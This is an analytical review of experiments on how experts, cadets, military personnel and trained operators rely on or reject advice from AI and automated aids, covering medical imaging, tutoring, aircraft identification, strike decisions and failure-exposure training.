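The aneurysm study has the most encouraging result for experts. In 30 readings of places where the software had raised a false alarm, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm 19 times without the software's markings but only seven times with them. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with the markings, compared with nine times without them. The three most experienced radiologists dismissed the false alarms in 19 of 30 readings, with or without the markings. They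 read the scans 23% faster with the software but were no more likely to accept a false alarm.

However, Kim and colleagues tested only whether each group changed. Finding a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another does not establish that the groups differ, and each group had only three people. The same software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its help.

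Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This complicates the earlier finding that people who feel accountable check automation more carefully. If radiologists expect to be blamed for overruling the machine but not for obeying it, accountability could increase over-reliance. Expertise would not help in that case, because the radiologist already suspects the machine is wrong.

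In the study by Rainey and colleagues, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for radiography students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The groups did differ significantly in how often they said the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind (32.7% of responses for students and 19.3% for radiographers). The test conditions were poor, since each person saw only three examinations and more than 40% of participants used a phone.

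The AI in Rainey's study made its mistakes on examinations that people found comparatively easy. Without its help, participants were right on 62% of the examinations the AI got wrong and 49% of those it got right. The eardrum study had the opposite pattern (41% and 67%), because the researchers had put the wrong advice on difficult images. An expert's knowledge protects a team best when the machine's errors are obvious to people, which varies from machine to machine.

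The autism result is the weakest, although it looks the most dramatic. When the advice was wrong, fully trained clinicians made four correct decisions out of six, and clinicians still in training made none out of four. If the four correct decisions had fallen at random among the ten, all of them would have gone to the trained clinicians about 7% of the time. Leroy and colleagues also mistakenly left a sentence in one child's notes stating that the child had autism, while the AI suggested otherwise. For that child, the experiment partly tested which clinicians noticed the sentence.

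### Experts who reject good advice

The evidence on experts is less favourable in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, judge 96 videos with and without AI. In 16% of all cases, examiners gave a wrong answer although the AI had given them the right one.

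The published counts make it possible to work out both kinds of error for each group:

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |

Experts followed the AI's correct advice less often than non-experts and were no better at rejecting its incorrect advice. Roser and colleagues report that the groups differed significantly in how they changed their answers when the AI was right. Non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake, while experts were more likely to abandon a right answer that the AI had supported. Participants abandoned a right answer in this way only 11 times, and experts made five of those changes. The study had only four experts, so the difference needs to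 be replicated with more.

The experts were also more confident than the others, whether or not they were right. In interviews, examiners often could not explain why they had dismissed the AI, beyond saying that it "did not feel right". The experts were not much more accurate than the others, so their confidence was a poor reason to overrule an AI that was right in 85% of these cases.

Accepting the AI's answer in every case would have raised the share of correct answers by about 11 percentage points, more than either group actually gained from its advice. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, which is too high because it doesn't subtract the 55 cases in which the examiner was right and the AI was wrong.

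### Tutors, quiz players and data analysts

Office tasks less often have a certain answer than medical ones, but some of the experiments are larger. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example whether it credited the student's effort. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right about 80% of the examples.

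When participants saw only the AI's verdict, the tutors were wrong on 66.0% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for the recruits. On items the AI got right, the tutors were wrong 20.6% of the time and the recruits 13.4%. Both differences were significant. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the tutors' overall accuracy was lower, at 70.3% against 74.2%. That gap was not quite significant in this version of the task, but it was significant when Chen and colleagues averaged all the versions.

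Both groups did worse than the AI alone. If both had kept the same habits with a less accurate AI, the tutors would have done better than the other group only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time.

Without AI, the tutors did no better than the recruits at the task, scoring 69.6% against 71.4%, a difference well within chance. Everyone had first completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. Their greater independence from the AI therefore can't have come from knowing more answers. They resisted right and wrong advice alike, which looks more like the effect of confidence.

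The tutors were less independent when the AI added written reasons for its verdict. Their error rate on cases the AI got wrong rose from 66% to 75%, and they no longer differed significantly from the recruits. The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* were more clearly skilled, averaging about three years in competition, but the teams that answered best alone were not the best at using AI. One strong team rejected too much of the AI's help, one weak team accepted too much, and middling teams struck the best balance. The pattern is tentative because there were only nine teams, but it suggests that judging advice is partly a separate skill from answering questions.

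The players could also stop an AI teammate from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by leaving the AI active. The other team, a strong one, silenced its AI too readily and lost points the AI would have won.

Practice with the AI seems to have helped teams, although quiz skill did not. When two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% by the end. Players saw the AIs succeed and fail throughout the tournament, whereas a radiologist may not learn whether an AI was right until months after reading a scan. The improvement does not show that years of practice without such feedback would have the same effect.

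In all these experiments, people judged one answer at a time. Someone supervising an AI agent that does a long task has much more to check. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use such an agent on a data-analysis task taken from a hiring test. Eight had strong data-science skills and 12 did not.

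Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The instructions warned that the data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a measure of leaving from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the model's apparent near-perfect accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

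The experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned the agent's choices and reviewed its output closely, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted what came back. This care took time, and only two of the eight experts produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. But the experts' work was somewhat sounder, scoring 59% for validity against the novices' 50%. The experts also understood their work better, scoring 51% on questions about it against the novices' 22%.

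Two of the eight experts noticed that their model was circular, and no novice did. But three of the experts scored zero for understanding. One of those three gave the work to several agents, did not look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. That expert may well have had the skill to find the flaw but did not use it.

In this group, people with more expertise tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51), so the people who checked most were generally not the ones who distrusted AI. People with more trust felt more confident in their finished work, but the work was no better. Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses, which is fair for a study of 20 people from one company. The half-hour deadline is another limitation, because with a day the experts might have finished and kept their advantage in quality.

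### Why experience is hard to isolate

Researchers can randomly assign wrong advice but not years of experience, and people with long careers also differ from novices in age, confidence and having chosen to stay in the job. In the tutoring study, the supposed experts were younger than the recruits (average age 22 against 39), so age could explain some of the difference in how the two groups treated the AI. None of these experiments separated job skill from general knowledge of AI. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

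Planted errors are also more frequent than a good system's errors in daily use. The AI was wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms, 43% of the X-ray examinations and 14% of the eardrums. Frequent errors could make readers more cautious, so these experiments may underestimate how often people would follow a rare error. But readers in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, and may check less carefully than they would at work.

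The accuracy figures for wrong advice are weak evidence of whether AI helps patients overall. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The review treats simulated reading experiments, such as that of Dratsch and colleagues, as a source of hypotheses because they are single studies under artificial conditions.

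False alarms for rare conditions are an exception, because they can be more common in practice than in the laboratory. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose software catches 90% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it would raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. Someone monitoring a robot for rare threats would likewise need to dismiss most of its alarms without missing the real ones.

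Years in a job do not guarantee skill. Hedman and colleagues note that a doctor may practise for a decade without examining many ears. The Barrett's experts were barely more accurate than their colleagues, and the tutors were no more accurate than the recruits. Years of working with AI may build less skill than years without it, since one study in Sánchez's review found that endoscopists detected fewer growths unaided after using AI routinely. In the aneurysm study, however, years of neuroradiology correlated strongly with accuracy, and the most experienced readers were not swayed by false alarms. A commander choosing a supervisor would learn more from testing how well each candidate does the job without the machine than from counting years of service.

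## Survey experiments with cadets and serving soldiers

Soldiers are hard to gather in large numbers and harder to put in a simulator, so political scientists use a cheaper method. They present a short military decision in an online questionnaire, randomly vary a detail, such as whether advice comes from a human analyst or an algorithm, and compare what people decide. These survey experiments have reached thousands of people, and their results seem to conflict. American cadets followed an AI's bad advice less often than civilians of the same age, which looks like good judgement. Israeli military personnel were less willing to act on advice from an AI than from a person, which looks more like prejudice against AI.

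### Spotting enemy aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

Participants started with five practice aircraft, with immediate feedback and no time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely out of view. After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification. This adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the survey described it either as extensively tested and trained for the job or as still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

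The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. If it was right half the time, it was as uninformative as the advice from Holbrook's robot, though participants could not have known this. It would also have contradicted about half of each person's answers, however good they were at the task. So a person who changed fewer answers gave in to a smaller share of the disagreements, rather than simply facing fewer of them.

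Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they combined a two-question quiz with questions about programming, exposure to AI and use of AI products into a rough measure of AI literacy, which they call "AI background".

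The predicted chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI did rise and then fall:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether the change was a mistake or a correction. People with very little AI background and people with a lot changed their answers at fairly similar rates. The theory attributes this to aversion in people who know nothing about AI and to good calibration in people who know a lot, but the curve alone cannot show that their reasons differed.

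There is also little data at the top of the scale. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients imply that the 16% for overall background is the predicted value at a score of 1.0, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the same equation gives about 19%.

The equation also puts the peak in deference to the AI at a score of about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them deference rose with AI background. The unadjusted averages fit the theory better, peaking near the average score of 0.22 and falling beyond 0.31. A commander could reasonably conclude that a little knowledge of AI may not protect against over-trust, but there is only weak evidence that extensive knowledge does.

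An appendix tests this more directly. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake, rather than created one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence of good judgement than the curve, although it doesn't count good advice that people ignored. It is also unclear why knowing about AI would help someone recognise an aircraft's tail. People with more AI background may have been paying closer attention.

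People who were better at the task also changed fewer of their answers after advice from the AI. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25%, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The best performers changed about 20% of their answers when the AI was well tested and 16% when it was still in testing, while people who did badly in practice treated the two much the same. But people changed about 24% of their answers after advice from a well-tested human analyst, however well they had done in practice.

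However, few participants were skilled. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting the adviser's answer, so much of this apparent deference may have been people replacing one guess with another.

### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offered a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

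| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

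On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The error rates cover only the five easier aircraft, because the harder ones had a feature completely out of view, so participants could not always check the advice.

The raw and adjusted error rates differ mainly because they have different denominators. The public made 143 errors in 1,592 cases of AI advice (9.0%), and the cadets made 20 in 516 (3.9%). But the advice was right in about half of the cases, and following it in those cases could not have been an error. Halving the totals gives rates of about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, almost the same as the adjusted figures. The adjustment for age, sex, AI background and practice scores therefore changed very little.

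Even the adjusted figures understate how often people gave way to the AI, because a participant who had already misidentified the aircraft could not be misled by an AI that made the same mistake. If people did as well on the easier test aircraft as in practice, the public started with the right answer about 52% of the time and the cadets about 77%. On that assumption, the public gave up roughly 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 11%. These estimates are rough, because the time limit probably made everyone less accurate than in practice, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates imply.

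The figures for rejecting right advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues call such rejection "algorithm aversion" and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the public. They count 229 rejections in the roughly 258 cases where the cadets received right advice. For all of those to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to misidentify at least 229 of the 258 aircraft before seeing the advice. They had got only 23% wrong in practice.

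The count must therefore include many cadets who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The public's count, 718 supposed rejections in roughly 796 cases, must include many such people too. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, but the more basic problem is that many of these people agreed with the AI.

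The study's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias depends on the same count, so it is not supported either. The study also cannot show whether the cadets who resisted bad advice would have resisted good advice too. They may have been excellent at telling the two apart, or reluctant to change their minds about anything. As the earlier worked example showed, a merely stubborn cadet could make a poor supervisor for a reliable robot.

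The cadets responded to how the survey described the adviser, changing 8.5% of their answers when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates are about half those in the study's summary statistics, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact levels.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible if the descriptions were accurate, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The same habit could lead soldiers to over-trust a system if a contractor exaggerates how thoroughly it has been tested.

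The cadets were similarly cautious about advice from AI and from people. They changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, and the difference was not significant. Their general trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's, although they were less inclined to think that AI is more accurate than people. A questionnaire that measured only general trust would not have shown how differently the cadets and the public behaved.

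### Did West Point's training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as evidence that training works. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study found only that they differed from a sample of the public. It had no comparison group of untrained cadets. Kahn and colleagues say in their introduction that they cannot prove the training caused the difference, though their conclusion is more optimistic.

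Kahn and colleagues found no link between AI background and errors in their statistical model, although people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors if that knowledge had protected the cadets. The estimate leaned very slightly towards more errors. The model tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn had found earlier. But the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower than the public's after adjusting for AI background, so something the index did not capture must account for most of the gap.

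Kahn and colleagues also suggest that the cadets were further along the earlier study's curve, past the point where people rely on AI too much. This is doubtful, because the cadets' average score on the AI background index was 0.41, almost exactly where that study's equation predicts the most deference. The comparison is loose because Kahn and colleagues changed how they calculated the index, but it gives no reason to think that the cadets were well past the peak.

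Skill at the task is a more promising explanation. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. A cadet who can see that the tail is wrong for an enemy aircraft has a good reason to reject advice that it is one, whatever they know about AI.

The statistical model also seems to count against this, because practice scores did not predict errors either, but five aircraft are too few to measure anyone's skill well. For a cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft in the long run, the practice score would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Also, when the AI is wrong, a skilled spotter has usually started with the right answer and can be led to change it, while a poor spotter has often already made the same mistake as the AI. This could hide a real protective effect of skill.

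The two groups may also have differed in how hard they tried. The public's 52% is surprising given that they had instructions on what to look for, unlimited time and feedback after every answer. Some were probably clicking through the survey. Cadets who expect to command soldiers had more reason to take a military task seriously, and those who volunteered may have been the most motivated. Someone who isn't paying attention may change a right answer without particularly trusting AI.

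The surveys were also three years apart, and many more people had used AI by 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, partly because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about the identifications, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice could still have changed. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from an American academy, so nationality could explain some of the difference.

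Horowitz's comments to Defense One were more cautious than the headline. He said the result suggests that training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. A randomised trial within West Point would be a much stronger test. Half the cadets in a course could take the aircraft test before a lesson on AI and half after it, so the two groups would not differ in year, country or motivation.

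### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

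The project began by asking whether personnel would favor an AI or human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that they might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who would answer for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have too often assumed, without testing it, that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations.

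The experiments are useful evidence against that assumption, but "no automation bias" has a narrow meaning here, because they compared how readily people acted on information from an AI and from a human. A group could approve fewer strikes when advised by an AI than when advised by a person and still approve far too many bad ones. Its members' caution about the AI could also be good judgement rather than aversion.

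To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to include targets known to be wrong, such as a civilian house that the system had mistaken for a command post, and count how many people noticed. This is difficult because a decision to strike depends on values as well as facts. Two officers may agree about who is in a building but disagree about whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable.

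Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between the AI and the human analysts. The abstract describes this as a benefit of "explainable AI", which shows people some of the reasons or data behind a recommendation, and says that it encouraged more thoughtful evaluations. That may be right, but in the earlier tutoring experiment, written reasons made the trained tutors accept more of an AI's advice even when it was wrong. Making soldiers as comfortable with the AI as with a human analyst is an improvement only if the AI is as reliable as the analyst.

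A commenter on Schneier on Security writes that participants in the second experiment received the extra information, three pieces of source data for each strike. If so, the evidence that it closed the gap may come from comparing two experiments whose participants could have differed in other ways.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay compares personnel by rank or combat experience. According to the reader's comment, vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and holding conservative views were associated with approving more strikes, while technological literacy was associated with being more certain of the decision. These findings are second-hand, and the overconfident endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study showed that people can be certain and still be wrong.

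Without a civilian group, we also cannot tell whether military service made the participants more sceptical of AI. The American cadets treated an AI and a human analyst almost alike, while the Israeli personnel favoured the human. But the cadets were labelling aircraft in a questionnaire, whereas the Israelis were considering strikes, and their reluctance to rely on the AI was strongest where a strike would do the most collateral damage. Mislabelling an aircraft in a questionnaire does no such harm, so the stakes may explain the contrast better than nationality or training does.

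### Senior officers and trainees

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has compared people at opposite ends of a military career. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he describes a survey of nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system for a future war and rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, their trust in working with it. The descriptions varied in features such as the system's accuracy, its purpose and how closely people supervised it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows which features matter most.

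The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose such as collecting intelligence, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it protected civilians and friendly forces and when its use complied with international law. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for any strike system that left no human accountable.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports similar results for AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. He argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers uncritically defer to machines.

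The survey experiments show that senior officers have demanding standards, but people may not apply their standards when it matters, as Mosier's pilots showed with the false fire warning. Lushenko's officers were told how accurate each system was and had time to think. An officer supervising a real robot would often have to work out for themselves whether it was making mistakes.

Lushenko gave a similar survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to the Modern War Institute article, these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, especially when those systems contributed the most to the mission.

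This is some of the only direct evidence on how seniority affects attitudes to military AI, and it suggests that experienced officers are more demanding. The cadets were more willing to accept errors in exchange for success, but this does not show that they over-trusted AI, because they knew how accurate each imaginary system was. A senior officer might consider their attitude reckless, but teaching them how AI fails would not necessarily change it.

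The senior officers were also much older than the cadets, so the difference could reflect their generation as much as what they learned in the military. Lushenko found only limited differences in trust by rank among the senior officers, which he takes as a sign of a strong shared professional culture. But the survey covered only about 100 officers, all of them senior, so it could easily have missed an effect of rank. Each person gave nine ratings, and the resulting 800-plus observations help in comparing features of AI but much less in comparing people.

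The West Point study found that cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians did, and Lushenko found that other cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did. Nobody has given senior officers the aircraft test, so these findings at most suggest that caution grows steadily through a military career. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. These would be more informative than testing another class of cadets, since many people in those groups have done the jobs that AI would assist.

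### What a short survey can show about decisions under stress

Half of the West Point cadets finished the survey in 12 minutes or less. That was long enough to show how they reacted to unfamiliar advice, but the most serious cases of over-reliance may develop in other ways.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people become complacent when they have other work to do and the automation is usually right. The aircraft task met neither condition, since participants had no other work and the AI was right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets might therefore follow much more bad advice from an AI that had been right for a month.

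The task could not measure omission errors at all, because the survey went straight to the next aircraft when participants received no advice.

The surveys did include some time pressure. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often for the harder aircraft. But these aircraft could also have a feature completely hidden, and it is reasonable to rely more on an adviser when you can see less. Having a few seconds to answer at a keyboard is also only mildly stressful. Heavier pressure would probably make soldiers worse at checking the advice, as it did with Mosier's pilots, whatever they thought of AI beforehand.

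The number of decisions may matter too. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that identifies a hundred targets in a year and an AI that produces fifty in a day. He worries that armed forces would then carry out many more lawful strikes. Having so many targets would also leave less time to examine each one. An officer who carefully questions the AI's advice on a few strikes in a survey may not be able to do so for the fortieth strike of the day.

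In a real unit, individuals may also not get to decide for themselves whether to trust an AI system. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and Lushenko notes that leaders set norms that shape how subordinates use AI. A sceptical lieutenant might follow a system because the colonel has endorsed it. In the experiments, neither the cadets nor the Israeli personnel had a commander waiting for an answer.

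These influences mostly push towards over-reliance, so the surveys may make soldiers look more careful than they would be in combat. But reluctance to use military AI also appears outside surveys. The soldiers at Fort Carson avoided the autonomous functions of real robotic vehicles. Those vehicles had obvious technical faults, whereas the Israeli personnel were reluctant to act on a system's advice in a simulation, where a wrong decision could not harm anyone.

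## Training that exposes people to automation failures

The soldiers at Fort Carson had watched their robotic vehicles break down, while participants in the aircraft surveys had only read a description of their adviser. Failure exposure training gives trainees direct experience like the soldiers' by having them practise with a system that makes mistakes, in the hope that they will keep checking it afterwards.

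Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues tested this idea in a series of experiments. They warned every participant that the system could fail, but only some experienced a failure before the final test. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from experiencing a failure, not from knowing that one was possible.

### A spacecraft with an unreliable assistant

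Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, competing tasks like these make people complacent.

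Participants could check the aid by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could record everything they opened. The researchers set a standard for sufficient checking by working out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis. They then calculated the share of those readings that each person had opened. Someone who opened all of them scored 1, and someone who accepted the diagnosis without looking scored 0.

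*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes the first experiment, which had 24 participants. During training, some received wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did no more checking than the others while the aid was silent, when a fault it had missed could have been developing.

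More checking does not necessarily reduce errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that 21% of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to reliably compare error rates between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues then ran a companion experiment with the opposite kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

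Students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about a third more readings while the aid reported no faults. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18% of them failed to respond before the cabin reached a critical state, compared with 80% of those who had only heard a warning. These percentages correspond to two of 11 students and eight of ten, so the count seems to leave out two people. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

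By the second missed fault, the two groups were almost level, at 18% and 22%. The second group seems to have learned from a single failure during the test what the first had learned in training. The training let people learn this before a failure mattered, which is important for a squad that may not survive the first time its robot misses a tripwire.

### Protection against one kind of failure

The wrong diagnosis at the end of the test misled 74% of the students, with almost the same proportion in each group. On earlier faults, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. Experiencing missed alarms had made the students watch for them, but it had not made them more careful about the aid's diagnoses.

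The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened only 49% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. Yet they were no worse at watching the plant while the aid was silent, and no more likely to miss an unannounced fault. Testing students for one kind of error would therefore have been a poor way to predict who would make the other.

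A later experiment with 45 participants in a simulated plant found a similar pattern a week after training. Participants had trained with a system that worked perfectly, one that missed plant faults, or one that misdiagnosed them, and all then encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with the system that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did.

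Bahner and colleagues point out that this narrow effect, which Lee and See call specificity, is partly a good thing, because an aid with unreliable alarms may still give excellent diagnoses. If one missed alarm made operators doubt everything the aid did, they would waste effort and might reject good advice. But it also means that trainees need to meet failures of every important function, and instructors can stage only the failures that someone has thought of. For example, a squad that has practised with a robot that misses tripwires might still believe the same robot when it mistakes a farmer for a gunman.

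Trainees also have to notice that a failure has occurred. Bahner and colleagues asked the students to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute practice period an experimenter told them how they had done. Without such feedback, a person could train with a faulty system and come away thinking it had worked properly.

### When trust recovers but checking continues

Manzey and colleagues later tested 56 students who had passed a written test on diagnosing the plant's faults. Forty-two worked with an aid and 14 without one. The researchers warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses, but none had seen it fail beforehand. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

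The students had the skill to find this fault and had been warned, but many still relied too much on an aid when it offered a different answer. This is close to a direct test of whether knowing the job prevents over-reliance, although the students were newly trained rather than experienced.

Incomplete checking explained only some of the errors. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Students who caught the mistake slowed down when a reading contradicted the aid, but those who missed it did not.

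In a second experiment, they gave 88 students an aid that carried out repairs itself once the operator approved its diagnosis. According to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier report of this experiment, *Misuse of automation*, students first had to pass a 45-minute practical test of managing faults by hand. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the main session. After that, it was right either five or 20 times in a row before giving another wrong diagnosis.

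| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant and suggests that exposure to even one failure can reduce commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is therefore too pessimistic, unless "prevent" means "eliminate".

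But nearly all of the benefit came from students who had received only five correct diagnoses since the failure. After 20, the groups differed by one person. The total number of errors did not depend significantly on how long the aid had been right, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the protection faded or lasted. A commander would need to know that before relying on the protection.

The results on checking are more encouraging. Among students who worked through the longer session, those who had met an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not. This difference lasted throughout the session. Despite the extra checking, the students who had met an early failure did not take significantly longer to verify each diagnosis.

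Students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less once it had recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. An instructor who measured only trust late in the session might have thought the lesson had worn off.

A record of which readings people opened would not identify everyone at risk. Eleven students followed the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and five of them had opened all the necessary readings. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Like Mosier's pilots after the false fire warning, they recalled evidence that agreed with the machine. Only one student had understood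 that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

The published results do not compare how often the two groups rejected correct diagnoses, which could matter a great deal when an aid is accurate. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 diagnoses and 950 are right. If training cut the share of wrong diagnoses that operators followed from 20% to 5%, it would prevent about eight wrong repairs. But if it also made them reject one more of every hundred correct diagnoses, they would reject about ten more correct diagnoses in total. The training would then do slightly more harm than good if both errors were equally serious.

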